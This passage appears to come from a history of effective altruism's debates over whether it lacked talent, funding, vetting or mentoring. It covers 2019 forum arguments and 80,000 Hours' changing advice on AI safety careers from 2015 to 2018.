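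The author printed a friend's criticism of the essay's method below the essay. The friend said the essay tested one claim with two kinds of evidence: surveys in which leaders called themselves talent-constrained, and figures on how many applicants they rejected. Reported constraint and rejection rates could both be high at once, so the friend suggested testing narrower claims, such as whether employers rejected most operations managers with two years' experience. The friend also made much the same objection about pay as Naik had in 2014. The author later added a note at the top of the essay admitting that the meaning of "talent-constrained" had been "all over the place".

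The essay ended with an example of why the distinction matters to job seekers. If GiveWell could not otherwise fill a junior research post, the person who took it might be responsible for directing $2.4 million to good charities. If GiveWell could have hired someone only 10% worse, the figure fell to $244,000. An applicant who wrongly believes a post would stay empty may overestimate their contribution tenfold.

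### Why readers expected to be hired

Part of the trouble came from pairing "talent-constrained" with "funding-constrained". A charity short of money can use a dollar from anyone, so readers could easily suppose that one short of talent could use any able person. The pairing also made donations sound useless. One commenter on the February post could name five or even ten new charities that were always looking for money and could have used it to create jobs immediately. The commenter blamed surveys of established organisations for the belief that the movement had enough money. Applicants who believed that the movement needed talent and not money had no obvious way to contribute after being rejected.

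"Talent" also sounds like general ability, which the applicant had good reason to think they had. 80,000 Hours had encouraged this reading. As the 2020 essay pointed out, the organization had told readers that people who got involved in the community and proved their "general competence" had "a decent chance" of finding a role, whatever their qualifications. This is hard to reconcile with its later statement that the movement needed particular and fairly rare skills.

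The large sums at which leaders valued their staff in the surveys could give the same impression, because an employer who says that losing one colleague would cost it millions sounds desperate to recruit. But each sum is the value of one person, not a measure of how many vacancies there were, and 80,000 Hours noted in May 2019 that such values might be high because very few people suited the work. In October 2018, a commenter had warned the charity that publishing such figures alongside talk of talent gaps could lead people to train for these jobs in particular. There is less direct evidence for this cause than for the others, because the February post gave six reasons for applying so often and the survey figures were not among them.

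Several of those six reasons were about which jobs the applicant noticed. 80,000 Hours emailed them about jobs at the movement's organisations but never about one in biosecurity. They already knew which of these organisations were good, whereas biosecurity was a large and intimidating field they would have had to research. A job at a well-known organisation would also have meant they had "made it", while a master's degree in machine learning meant more years of preparation.

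Another commenter suggested that career advisers had unintentionally made this worse. Nearly all of them agreed that a job at a leading organisation in the movement was excellent for someone who suited it, but they disagreed about almost everything else, so applying to those organisations felt safe. The applicant could partly check this, because he had sent the same list of options to ten knowledgeable people. Six ranked the Open Philanthropy analyst job first. Their preferences for the remaining options split almost evenly between management at an organisation in the movement, biosecurity and the machine learning degree. Most of them therefore agreed about one exceptionally competitive job, but they had no general preference for the movement's own organisations.

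Far more people wanted these jobs than could get one. Some 20 organisations had 20 to 40 openings a year between them, so the hundred or more people with very strong CVs who applied to Open Philanthropy could have filled every vacancy for at least two and a half years. In April 2019, a writer under contract to 80,000 Hours explained that the charity's readers heard so much about so few employers because it rarely missed an opening at an organisation in the movement but did not hear about many good jobs elsewhere. The writer thought most people's best options were outside these organisations.

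Personal invitations to apply raised hopes further. The applicant took the first ones they received to mean they were halfway to a job, and a friend had described one as "really close" to an offer. This surprised Muehlhauser, because Open Philanthropy's invitations were only lightly personalised, and he said the hiring committee was discussing the problem. But Open Philanthropy had good reason to keep inviting people. He thought there was at least a one in four chance that three of its five new analysts would not have applied without encouragement. Two of the four people who reached the Effective Altruism Foundation's trial had also applied only after the foundation persuaded them.

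The job market had also changed faster than the advice. Muehlhauser wrote that getting a job at the leading organisations had become much harder over the previous couple of years, and that many people, himself included to some extent, had not realised this until very recently. Staff at these organisations, some of them senior, were surprised to hear from the applicant that another had turned them down. The applicant estimated that about half the employers they approached were surprised at how strong the field was. More than one person had seriously encouraged the applicant to apply to be Open Philanthropy's chief operating officer, a post that went to someone who had run operations for Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign.

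### Who was responsible for the misunderstanding

80,000 Hours had accepted some of the blame in its November article, and one of its staff, Howie, did so again in the comments on the February post. He was replying to someone who had failed to get coaching from the charity and could not understand why a movement short of talent made so little use of it. Speaking only for himself, Howie wrote that 80,000 Hours thought the term "talent gaps" had caused a lot of confusion and that "it's partly our fault". The contractor who wrote in April said the November article had appeared only after the confusion was widespread and had not helped as much as 80,000 Hours might have hoped.

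In 2021, people were still arguing about how to divide the blame. A forum post about the movement's need for mentors used "talent constraints" as an example of advice that readers garble when nobody is there to correct them. According to the post, 80,000 Hours had made a narrow claim about particular skills, and people had turned it into a general appeal for talent. A critic replied that the phrase was "definitely not just a mistranslation", since the 2017 survey had used it outright, alongside seemingly incredible estimates of what recent hires were worth. The critic also complained that the post didn't cite the articles it discussed.

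The author added a link to Todd's 2015 essay, which they had meant to include. They defended the example as an illustration, but agreed that 80,000 Hours or the Centre for Effective Altruism had probably communicated badly elsewhere and that the essay itself could have been clearer. They estimated that advice people already give in conversation takes about two years to appear in writing, by which time the situation may have changed.

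The texts support both positions. Todd's essay described the bottleneck as finding people with "a specific skill set", and the surveys that asked about talent constraints also listed the skills leaders wanted, so a careful reader could have found the narrower claim. But the ratings applied to talent as a whole, and 80,000 Hours used the general phrase in its own articles until late 2018.

Many insiders misjudged the situation too, which is the strongest evidence against blaming careless readers. The applicant had consulted people who worked at these organisations and knew the movement's ideas well, and many of them also expected a good candidate to find a job fairly easily. None of them could have learned how many people were applying in 2018 by reading the 2015 essay more closely. Employers had those numbers, but few had published them.

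## Vetting, mentoring and management as rival explanations in 2019

Between February and May 2019, writers on the EA Forum tried to explain why a movement with plenty of money left so many able people without work. They blamed a shortage of grantmakers, mentors, personal connections, organisation or pay. Most of these explanations amount to saying the movement was absorption-constrained, but they lead to different advice. The movement needs more grantmakers if the existing ones are too busy to read proposals, but if few good proposals reach them, it needs people who can help others develop projects.

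### Alfrink's case that grantmakers could not keep up

Toon Alfrink set out the first view in *EA is vetting-constrained* (2019), posted on 9 March, shortly after the rejected applicant's account. He was anonymous at first because he was associated with projects that might need money from the funders he was criticising, and he revealed his name in the comments after the post was well received. He thought the movement had billions of dollars and a surplus of talented people looking for work. He estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organisations would love to use the money to hire them, and said he knew at least five of the founders personally.

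Alfrink suggested two reasons why the money did not reach them. Grantmakers might have high standards and believe that weak new organisations would do damage, for instance to the movement's reputation with universities and governments. Or they might be badly understaffed, in which case a grantmaker who could not check a project in time would find it safer to give it nothing or to fund an established organisation. He thought both were probably true but stressed the second.

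His evidence was mostly anecdotal. One grantmaker interviewed a start-up and then rejected it. When the founders pressed for a reason, it said it lacked the expertise to evaluate projects on existential risk and relied more on references. Another start-up approached at least four grantmakers. Three deferred to the fourth, which promised a decision in November, postponed it to December and then until after the holidays, and had still not replied in March. It had once told the founders that it did not have the capacity to review their application properly.

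Alfrink heard these stories from disappointed applicants. They show that some funders lacked the time or knowledge to judge the projects, but not that the projects deserved money.

He also thought that EA Funds, whose managers choose grants on behalf of donors, gave mostly to safe bets. The manager of one payout had written that the recipients were much less short of funding than before, and had suggested they spend the money on things like child care and better electronics. A commenter pointed out that this payout dated from August 2018 and that the next two had included less established projects. Another said the earlier caution mostly reflected one manager's lack of time. If so, the change supports Alfrink, because the funds found newer projects once other people took over. But the new managers may also have had different standards.

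Someone else added that Open Philanthropy had recently changed how it funded organisations serving the movement, partly because it felt it was not vetting them as well as it wanted. It also believed that other donors overestimated how deeply it had investigated them. So even established organisations may have received less scrutiny than donors assumed.

Alfrink's remedy was to expand vetting and then fund more organisations, which would go on to hire the people who could not find jobs.

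### What grantmakers and experts replied

Denise Melchin, who managed the EA Meta Fund, replied that vetting had not been a bottleneck there. The fund is the part of EA Funds that supports projects serving the movement itself. It had found all its earlier grantees through personal contacts and had just held its first open application round. That round drew far fewer applications than she expected, and she could have spent more time on them.

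She estimated that the fund had supported about a quarter of applicants. She was reasonably confident that about half fell below the bar, so she did not investigate them further. The remaining quarter seemed borderline, and she often looked into these, but what she found confirmed her first impression. After asking around, she concluded that people were starting few projects of this kind, and that the fund was limited by mentoring and by how actively it sought out projects. She wanted to try publishing a request for proposals. A year later she wrote that all this was "sadly still true", with about 12 applications in each round.

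This is the clearest evidence against Alfrink's explanation, but it covers only one kind of project, and Melchin said other funding areas were different. A small number of applications also does not prove that few people had ideas. Some founders may not have heard about the round, or may have assumed that only people who knew the managers had a chance.

Claire Zabel, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker who funded work in the movement, thought "vetting" described the bottleneck roughly but not exactly. Funders had already made some of the easiest good grants, and the next ones took more effort. She might have to investigate people she didn't know, advise an inexperienced team, or persuade a project to change its goals. Often someone had a vague idea and needed help to sharpen it, plan the project and find colleagues. She wanted the movement to produce more experienced grantmakers who could also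 mentor new projects.

Zabel also suspected that lowering Open Philanthropy's bar for grants would be bad for the world, but said she could not easily explain why. Alfrink's contrary view that standards were too high was also a personal impression. Another commenter observed that the need for vetting depends on the bar. A funder with a low enough bar needs no vetting, and one with a high enough bar will make no grants however much it vets. A shortage of vetting may therefore mean that funders need more staff or that they are asking for too much assurance, and this commenter leaned towards the second explanation.

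Jan Kulveit, who had led the Czech effective altruism association, thought the main shortage was of time from senior people with good judgement and knowledge of the subject. If a start-up wants to work partly on AI alignment, a grantmaker usually has to ask an expert about it, and junior experts hesitate to endorse anything ambitious. The few experts whose opinion would settle the matter are busy with other work. He therefore expected extra grantmakers to help less than Alfrink hoped.

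A hypothetical fund shows how these answers fit together. It receives 40 applications a year, and its grantmakers have 600 hours to assess them. If each application takes 10 hours, they could assess 60, so the number of applications is the limit. If each takes 20 hours because the easy cases have gone, they can assess only 30, leaving ten unread. Suppose each also needs three hours from an outside expert who can spare 30 hours a year. The fund can then finish only ten assessments, even if it doubles its number of grantmakers.

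One commenter doubted that most projects needed so much expertise to evaluate. Venture capitalists are rarely leading experts on the companies they back, and many of the movement's funders already relied on factors such as the strength of the founding team. The commenter granted that complex or research-heavy projects might be different. The objection is therefore weakest for the projects Kulveit had in mind, which concerned AI alignment and the long-term future.

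Training more grantmakers also runs into the limits Karnofsky had described at GiveWell. A reader guessed that they could do substantially more good as a grantmaker and mentor than in their current job, but suspected that funders could not use more people in that role. Another participant agreed and guessed that the shortage was in managing, mentoring and vetting the grantmakers themselves.

### Ways to spread the work of vetting

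Several people in the thread wanted to spread the work of vetting more widely. One suggested that people earning to give should practise by joining donor lotteries, in which donors pool their money and a random draw picks one of them to allocate it all. If a hundred people each put in $10,000 across ten lotteries, ten of them would each have $100,000 to allocate, enough to fund a new organisation for a year. The winners would then have a good reason to learn how to judge new organisations. The commenter later became somewhat less enthusiastic about the idea.

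A commenter who was helping to run the EA Angel Group, a network of private donors, reported that members had referred fewer proposals to the group than he expected. He had also been trying for about five months to discuss sharing applications with EA Grants, the Centre for Effective Altruism's programme for small projects. Private donors were therefore short of proposals while at least one start-up waited months for an answer. A shared application form would have helped both. The commenter argued that no funder should be too confident that it had good reasons for rejecting the remaining proposals, because successful venture capital firms regularly turn down companies that later become worth billions.

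In 2021 Alfrink returned to the thread and proposed a process that relied less on the initial funding decision. Funders would readily make small grants at first, talk to the recipient after each short period, and stop paying once they no longer believed in the project. One funder had supported Alfrink's own AI safety education project this way, talking with him for about an hour each month, and when it eventually withdrew the money, that persuaded him to give the project up. Such conversations take about 12 hours a year, less than one assessment in the harder version of the invented fund. The funder also learns from the project's work, as GiveWell learned from trial periods.

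Alfrink contrasted this with a recent rejection. His team had given the application a 20% chance of success, and he complained that the one-word refusal contained only about 0.3 bits of information. His figure is correct, since an outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, which is 0.32 when p is 80%. An applicant who learns so little can hardly improve the next proposal, so his complaint was partly about mentoring.

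### Personal connections and hierarchy

Ray Arnold, who worked on the discussion site LessWrong, believed the shortages of talent, management and mentorship were all aspects of one limit on how many people knew each other. In *Dealing with Network Constraints* (2019), he explained that new projects have no money or time to search widely for people, so founders start working with people they know. Most projects need a website, someone to run operations, and people to sit through boring meetings and deal with taxes. Arnold thought the typical member of the movement could do this work, but only if they heard about the project early enough.

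His main example was his own job. About two years earlier he had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, and he soon joined LessWrong's team of two, who already knew his abilities well. The team had since grown to five. He guessed that his colleagues were between the 60th and 90th percentiles, not in the top 1%. He recommended that newcomers try projects in their spare time, and that they save 10% of their income and donate 1% so that they could afford to leave their jobs. Some might then take an ordinary job in a city where the movement was active and get to know people there. Anyone who helped a small project become an institution would also create places for later arrivals.

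A reader asked how many people could follow this path. Arnold replied that LessWrong hired only one or two people a year, and he guessed that between 5 and 30 organisations hired between 5 and 100 people a year between them. The reader concluded that so few jobs could not support thousands of people. Arnold had already said that the path couldn't handle that many. Newcomers could start projects with each other, but he expected them to make mistakes because they lacked background, and eventually to need advice from experienced people, who had little time to give. A person who follows his advice may well improve their own chances, but unless they also help to create new jobs, they mostly do so by reducing the chances of someone less well connected.

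Kulveit wanted the movement to be organised more deliberately. In a 2018 post, *Optimal level of hierarchy for effective altruism*, he had described it as a network and asked what structure it should have. He gave his answer on 6 March 2019 in *What to do with people?*, where he argued that the movement relied too heavily on prioritisation. If several hundred people with similar educations and interests each look for the best possible job, he argued, they will all apply to be research analysts at Open Philanthropy, leaving specialised posts empty and much other useful work undone.

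Kulveit proposed breaking each problem into parts and finding people to take responsibility for them. For example, nobody can easily coordinate 10,000 individuals, or even 200 local groups, but 5 to 25 regional coordinators could; with ten, each would look after 20 groups of about 50 people. 80,000 Hours could also write up what it knew about coaching and let the dozens of people paid to organise local groups give more of the advice. He guessed that a structure of specialised advisers could grow about a hundred times larger than one organisation that picked out the most promising few.

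Kulveit offered little direct evidence. He did estimate that applicants had together spent years of work competing for some jobs, and he thought the same effort spent planning such structures would produce at least a few good plans. One commenter replied that the leading organisations were short of managers, with "a hundred people requiring management for every one person willing to manage others". On this view, Kulveit's proposal would use up managers who were already scarce. The commenter suggested teaching people to manage themselves. Kulveit worried that people who had simply been urged to start things would find it harder to see what was worth starting.

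Another objection was that much of the new structure would depend on volunteers. GiveWell had found volunteers unreliable, and Rethink Charity had moved from volunteers to paid staff. Kulveit, who had co-founded the Czech chapter of Wikimedia, pointed to Wikipedia, which volunteers had written and organised almost entirely. He agreed that purely volunteer organisations were difficult, but thought that one staff member for every five volunteers made them much easier.

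Kulveit also compared two teams that each supply one full-time equivalent. The first has ten volunteers who each give a tenth of a working week, and the second has six such volunteers and a coordinator who gives four-tenths of a week. He believed the second team would achieve much more, because one person could give enough attention to coordinating the rest. If he was right, the movement could make use of many more people than it had managers for at the time, but each group would still need a coordinator with a good part of the week free, and often funding for that time.

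A reader later cited the proposal as one of several reasons for starting the Local Career Advice Network, which collected what was known about giving careers advice and helped local organisers use it.

### The search for Task Y

In *Can the EA community copy Teach for America?*, posted on 21 February 2019, Alex Lawsen asked what kind of work would need very little of anybody's attention. He quoted Nick Beckstead's remark on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the movement had no "scalable use of a lot of people". Beckstead's example of an organisation that did have one was Teach for America, which trains talented people and puts them to work in American schools. He thought the movement's nearest equivalent was earning to give.

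Lawsen called the missing activity "Task Y". It should have some or all of three properties:

- People who can't choose their careers entirely on altruistic grounds can still do it usefully.
- It is clearly effective, and doesn't become much less so as more people do it.
- The people who do it can see the good it does.

He had joined Teach First, the British version of the programme, after university. It asked for only two years, and he was told that several large consultancies let its graduates skip the first two stages of recruitment. Many people he met there said they would never otherwise have considered teaching. He thought a similarly limited commitment might draw people further into effective altruism, but worried that it could become a "stopping stone", where people who would have done more settled for the easier task.

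Lawsen acknowledged that Task Y might not exist. Jon Behar of The Life You Can Save replied that effective donating was Task Y, and suggested that donors try to beat their "personal best" each year by giving more or choosing better. Lawsen had worried that people set up a standing order and forget about it, but the discussion persuaded him that earning to give had more of the properties of Task Y than he had thought. He later added forecasting as a candidate, because students and others without spare money could take part.

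Kulveit disagreed when a commenter on his post made the same case for earning to give. He asked how much more effective work would happen if Open Philanthropy had another $1 billion. He also said that a philosophy postdoc in Prague might earn as little as £1,100 a month and should almost certainly not give up academia to donate. Others pointed to GiveDirectly, which Todd had named as an exception in 2015. They thought it could use hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

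Other commenters preferred a long list of small tasks, such as translating, editing and design. One, a student, described volunteering for Faunalytics, which does research for animal advocates. The student began by reformatting old articles, went on to write 800-word summaries of research, and was then trusted with data from an annual survey. Faunalytics could therefore judge the student's ability on work it needed anyway, so vetting took little extra effort. But the student was not sure the work had done much good, and found it easy to let a commitment of a few hours a week slip to none. Another commenter, who had managed volunteers, said that only a small minority would keep working without some benefit to themselves, and that high turnover could make the effort not worthwhile.

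### Pay, prestige and the wrong applicants

Some of the mismatch may have had nothing to do with grantmakers or mentors. In *Simultaneous Shortage and Oversupply* (January 2019), Kaufman puzzled over why employers took so long to find programmers when many programmers in the movement wanted to move into direct work. In an email survey of 40 people, mostly engineers, 30% were interested in switching to more valuable work and another 40% were potentially interested. OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and GiveDirectly all had openings.

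Kaufman listed ten possible reasons. The jobs might be in the wrong cities, pay too little or seem too risky to parents of young children. Programmers might not know about them, or might wrongly assume they weren't good enough. Some might want a combination that no employer offered, such as high pay and work on global poverty. He doubted that ability was the main problem, since he knew a number of engineers who wanted to switch and had already met Google's fairly high standards. He offered these reasons as guesses, and people who are interested in switching may never apply.

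Behar put pay first in his essay on the movement's labour market, which restated Naik's objection about salaries. He proposed calling an organisation talent-constrained only if it could not easily get the people it needed while offering competitive pay. Under Todd's 2015 definition, an employer that paid too little could still have a large talent gap.

Behar also explained why the movement could be short of experienced people while having too many beginners. An experienced candidate may give up hundreds of thousands of dollars to join a small charity, much more than a recent graduate would, and is more likely to have children and a mortgage. Behar added an argument from Milan Griffes, a former GiveWell analyst, that these jobs come with status, a sense of purpose and membership of an elite group. Griffes had been surprised by how people in the movement treated him when they learned he worked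 at GiveWell, even though his post was entry-level. Behar thought younger candidates valued these benefits more, so jobs with low salaries but high prestige would attract the kind of applicants organisations already had in abundance.

A friend of Griffes had argued that employers could shorten the queue of applicants by paying less. Griffes doubted this because many people would want the jobs anyway, and an employee of 80,000 Hours warned that lower pay might put off the most experienced applicants first. Behar wanted higher pay for hard-to-fill roles. He suggested offering around $100,000 to a good candidate who could earn $75,000 at another non-profit and $150,000 in business, so that the candidate would still make a sacrifice, but a much smaller one.

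Behar admitted that there was little data on how the organisations' pay compared with the alternatives. Even if he was right about pay, raising it would mainly help to fill senior roles, because junior staff would still need vetting and training.

### Which explanations the evidence could separate

A reader of Alfrink's post asked grantmakers what share of applicants were clearly good enough, what share clearly weren't, and what share remained uncertain because funders lacked the time or expertise to evaluate them. The answers would have helped to settle whether vetting or mentoring was the limit. If vetting were the limit, the uncertain share would be large and applications for good projects would wait unread. If mentoring were the limit, few fundable projects would arrive and grantmakers would have time to spare.

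Only Melchin gave percentages, and they fit the mentoring explanation for projects serving the movement. The start-up that waited from November to March fits the vetting explanation at a different funder. Both explanations can be correct, since the funders covered different fields and did not share their applications. Zabel's reply falls between the two, because a mentor might turn a vague proposal into a fundable one, and the same experienced person often has to both mentor applicants and vet proposals.

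The evidence did not show whether projects were rejected because funders had too little capacity to vet them or because funders had high standards. Nobody in the thread had tracked how rejected projects turned out when they found money elsewhere, which would have been necessary to tell the two explanations apart.

The Meta Fund's first open round was a weak test of Arnold's explanation. If many people the managers didn't know had good projects in need of funding, the round should have attracted them, but it received few applications. The best evidence on pay was the very low withdrawal rate in Open Philanthropy's 2018 hiring search. Salary was probably not driving away many people who had already applied, but Behar was mainly concerned about experienced people who would never apply. Kulveit's and Lawsen's ideas could be tested only by trying them.

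In July 2020, Agarwalla's *Collection of constraints in EA* listed claims that the movement was short of vetting, connections, specific skills and willingness to take risks. The table shows what one would expect under each of the 2019 explanations.

| Proposed limit | What one would expect to see | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Good proposals wait for months, and funders favour familiar names | More grantmakers, shared applications, small first grants |
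| Standards set too high | Funders reach decisions in time, but projects they reject do well with other money | A lower bar |
| Senior experts' time | Extra grantmakers barely shorten the queue | Ways to get more use from each hour of expert advice |
| Mentoring and outreach | Few fundable proposals arrive, and grantmakers have spare time | Requests for proposals, and help for people with early ideas |
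| Personal connections | New projects hire friends, and equally able strangers never hear of the jobs | Savings, spare-time projects and introductions |
| Structure and management | Similar people compete for the same few jobs while other useful work goes undone | Coordinators, delegation and training in management |
| No task that many people can do | Interested people ask how to help and drift away | Donating, forecasting or a list of small tasks |
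| Pay | Senior posts stay open while beginners queue for junior ones | Higher salaries for the roles that are hard to fill |

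## What people were told about working on AI safety, 2015 to 2019

80,000 Hours ranked AI safety among the world's most pressing problems and advised people who wanted to work on it. In 2015 it described the field's shortage of people cautiously and set a high academic bar. In 2017 its appeals became more urgent and addressed more kinds of people. In November 2018 it named four kinds of specialist that the field needed and warned readers that any one attempt to get a job would probably fail. But most of this later advice had appeared before, and in September 2017 a recruiter at the Future of Humanity Institute had explained why most talented people would not find a place.

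### The first guides

A month after Todd's essay on talent gaps, 80,000 Hours published a career review of research on AI risk, *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks from* (2015). Its staff spoke to leading academics, the head of MIRI and managers at AI companies. 80,000 Hours reported that some organisations, particularly those with strong ties to universities, appeared to be "talent constrained" because they found it harder to identify researchers they wanted to hire than to raise money. It added that this was recent and that the field could become short of money again.

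Unlike Todd's inequality, which depends on how much a worker adds, this test compares how hard an organisation finds two tasks. An institute with many able applicants is still talent-constrained by this test if it cannot tell which of them would do good research.

80,000 Hours divided the work into strategic research, forecasting and technical research, and saw room for economists, philosophers and historians as well as computer scientists and mathematicians. Candidates had to care strongly about the issues and enjoy both research and philosophical questions. For technical work, they also had to be able to do well in a PhD or master's programme at a top-20 computer science or mathematics department. A PhD was the natural next step, though some people could skip it. Other academics did not yet respect the field much, so joining it carried some professional risk, but people who left could find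 good jobs in the technology industry.

The following spring, 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) put total funding for the research at well under $10 million a year. It named research in philosophy, computer science and mathematics as the main opportunity. This short announcement offered economists and historians less encouragement than the career review had.

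### The appeals of 2017

In March 2017, 80,000 Hours published a much longer profile of the problem by Robert Wiblin, its director of research. He estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working directly on making AI safe. Spending would reach about $9 million that year, up from $3 million in 2015, and he expected more large funders to arrive. Since there was "a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers", he called the problem "primarily talent constrained", with a particular need for innovative researchers.

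For technical research, Wiblin kept roughly the same academic standard as in 2015. He said a reader might suit the work if they could complete a PhD at a top-20 programme, even if they had not done one. He was more welcoming about non-research jobs, which he thought would suit a large number of people. About half the staff of a research organisation do these jobs, and he listed personnel management, events, media, web design and accounting among the skills needed.

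His examples show how such staff can help an organisation hire more people. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh managed the Future of Humanity Institute from 2011 to 2015, while its director was writing a book. In that time he more than doubled its funding and helped it grow from 5 to 16 staff. Niel Bowerman, a physics student who had planned to go into climate policy, became the institute's assistant director and helped raise £3 million, which allowed it to hire more researchers.

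Wiblin listed the ten most significant organisations and linked to their vacancies, but he did not estimate how many jobs there were. His figures allow a rough guess. Spending had tripled in two years, which is growth of about 73% a year. If the field had 100 people and staff grew at the same rate, it would add about 73 jobs in a year. If half of those were support jobs, about 37 would be left for researchers of all kinds worldwide. So the field could have needed people urgently and still have had very few openings.

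A month earlier, Ray Arnold, posting as Raemon (2017), had asked in *What Should the Average EA Do About AI Alignment?* what to tell people who were convinced that AI was probably the most important problem but doubted that they had the talent to help. A common answer was that the field needed careful, clever people who could work out for themselves what to do, because nobody could tell them. Arnold thought this made some sense, but that only a few sorts of people could realistically contribute that way.

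80,000 Hours used its most urgent language in June, when it turned to policy. Wiblin (2017) interviewed a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute for the podcast episode *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists and policy*. 80,000 Hours also listed the episode as "The world desperately needs AI strategists. Here's how to become one."

In the interview, Wiblin and Brundage described fewer vacancies than the titles suggested. Wiblin said he quite often met very smart people who wanted to work on AI policy, but that few groups were hiring for it. Brundage advised them to apply widely and to work in neighbouring fields if they could not immediately get the right job. He mentioned university posts and general policy jobs at technology companies. He described policy jobs at AI laboratories as "pretty competitive" and expected competition to ease only a little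 as the teams grew. When Wiblin asked whether there was a vacancy he particularly wished someone would fill, Brundage named a policy researcher post at DeepMind.

Brundage also said that people with no technical background could help, for example by summarising what scholars knew about surveillance and coercion in authoritarian states. But a useful contribution was not necessarily a paid job. Wiblin suggested that the field would suit people who could meet others, attract funding and create their own opportunities, and Brundage agreed that the field was still changing quickly. This resembles the path Arnold described in 2019, which only a few people could follow.

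The interview accompanied a longer career guide, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (Brundage, 2017), which covered what to study and where to apply. 80,000 Hours edited the guide in later years, so some of its present wording may not date from 2017. In the edited version, Brundage still calls his list of eight places for long-term policy research nearly comprehensive. He says the small pool of talent gives people a chance of rising quickly, and recommends applying for important posts as soon as they open, "so long as you have a back-up plan". But a small pool helps applicants only if there are jobs. If only three people in the world are qualified and all of them want the one vacancy, their average chance of getting it is one in three.

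### Flynn's warning about capacity

Carrick Flynn had been the main recruiter at the Future of Humanity Institute for over a year and managed its AI strategy programme. On 27 September 2017 he published *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, writing for himself rather than the institute. He thought most people interested in AI strategy, including extremely talented ones, would find it hard to contribute directly in the near term, because one research skill was scarce and institutions had limited capacity to "absorb and utilize new researchers effectively".

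Flynn called the rare skill "disentanglement research", and EA Forum's *Disentanglement research* credits him with coining the term. It means taking a subject whose basic concepts and methods are still unclear and turning it into questions that other people can study. Ben Garfinkel, one of Flynn's reviewers, gave the example of asking what range of ways AI could plausibly develop, and how the right policy would differ between them. Until a researcher has described those possibilities clearly, it is hard to say which of them a proposed law would suit.

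According to Flynn, the other jobs depended on this work. Disentanglement would produce clearer questions, ordinary researchers could answer them, and their answers would show what to recommend to governments. Many more people could then find work putting the recommendations into practice. Flynn could think of only three or four recommendations robust enough to make at the time, such as funding safety research and avoiding an arms race. Acting on less robust ones was risky, because it is easier to start an arms race than to stop one.

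This adds a fourth limit to the invented institute from earlier, which could hire only as many people as its money, applicants and managers' time allowed. Suppose the institute can pay five salaries, has twelve qualified applicants and can supervise six recruits, but has only two research projects clear enough to hand to anyone. It can hire two people, and more applicants or managers would not help. If a researcher on the staff turned a vague question into three more projects, the institute could hire five. Karnofsky had seen a similar problem at GiveWell, where senior staff had to do a new kind of research themselves before they could teach it.

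Flynn thought few people had the skill and that it was very hard to tell in advance who did. He had tried the work himself and failed, and had watched much cleverer people struggle with it. The only good sign he knew of was having already done it well, so a newcomer could qualify only by doing the research first, without a job. He suggested that unsure readers pick a question and try. One commenter on *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* said the idea itself needed some disentangling, and objected that a great deal depended on a skill so hard to identify.

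He considered the lack of institutional capacity a smaller problem, but one that made the research shortage worse. The Future of Humanity Institute alone had to fill four operations posts in the next few months, and other organisations in the field had similar gaps. Without operations staff, it was hard to build effective research groups. One of his reviewers said the field badly needed new institutions to house the research, but nobody could know which ones to build until researchers had answered more of the basic questions.

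Flynn did not want to discourage anyone, and wrote that "if you want to work in this space, you are wanted in this space". He urged people with the rare skill, or with expertise in fields such as Chinese politics or international relations, to get in touch. He advised everyone else to build their skills and seek influential positions, especially in the United States government, so that they would be ready if the field one day needed to mobilise many people at short notice.

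He was therefore recruiting people into a reserve rather than offering them jobs. This could be good for the world even if most of them never worked at an AI institute. But each person would have to prepare, perhaps for years, without knowing when the research would advance far enough for their skills to be needed. A degree in economics or a post in government would be useful anyway, while a year spent studying only AI strategy might not be.

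Flynn's own career could have misled people about how to get into the field. About two years earlier, he had flown from the United States at four days' notice to take a three-week contract as the institute's office manager. He said his CV was already strong and his route was not typical. A reviewer warned against encouraging highly qualified people to take junior operations jobs in the hope of moving straight into research, and Flynn thought the warning was probably right.

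A commenter who said they had an inside view of policymaking in Washington disagreed with the advice to wait. The commenter argued that other people would make AI policy whether or not strategists felt ready, and that those who took part early would have more influence later. China had recently published a national AI plan, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had an AI programme and was hiring. If the commenter was right, some people could have been useful immediately in government or at established think tanks, and the shortage of places was mainly at the movement's own institutes. Another commenter suggested consulting experts in other fields, who would not need years of preparation.

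Flynn's post is one recruiter's opinion and is now labeled "No longer endorsed". His reviewers disagreed about how many clear questions remained and how important disentanglement was. Karnofsky and Muehlhauser were among those who commented on drafts, though Flynn stressed that they did not necessarily agree with him. Still, leading figures in the movement had seen a detailed warning about limits on absorbing people more than a year before 80,000 Hours revised its language.

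### From support staff to leaders of operations

The advice on operations also changed. Wiblin had included operations among the support roles that many people could fill, and Flynn had described experienced managers and administrators as especially needed. In a March 2018 article, 80,000 Hours called operations management one of the movement's biggest bottlenecks.

In November, 80,000 Hours' article on talent gaps described the need in AI much more narrowly. The field needed people skilled in operations, it said, especially those who could run a non-profit with fewer than 50 staff or an academic institute, and who understood the long-term issues. An event organiser who read Wiblin's profile in 2017 could reasonably have thought that the field needed them, but would have had much less reason to think so after reading the new description.

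The change may have reflected a shift in hiring needs as well as a correction of wording. If operations jobs were among those that had recently become easier to fill, either the appeal for operations staff had worked or other changes had brought in applicants, and the remaining need was for more senior people. The decline in mentions of operations in the 2019 survey fits this explanation. But the March article cannot have caused the whole change, because employers were also running recruitment events and inviting people to apply.

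### The four profiles of November 2018

80,000 Hours said that four groups were in short supply in AI, including operations staff. The table compares its descriptions of these groups with what readers had learned from the 2017 profile and interview.

| Work | In 2017 | In November 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | People capable of a PhD at a top-20 programme | Machine learning researchers who understand AI safety, especially those able to do work that defines the field |
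| Support and operations | Many people who can do a support job to a high standard | People able to run a small non-profit or an academic institute, who understand the long-term issues |
| Strategy research | People with analytical skills, including good summarisers of existing work | Researchers able to do disentanglement |
| Government | People willing to build a career and take opportunities as they arise | People with the expertise and standing to hold influential posts, who are dedicated to the issue |

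Every description became more demanding, and the one for strategy research used Flynn's term. But in 2017 Wiblin and Brundage were mostly describing who might suit the work, whereas in 2018 80,000 Hours was naming the people the field found hardest to get. The 2018 descriptions were not minimum requirements, since an employer might still hire a capable researcher who will never define a field.

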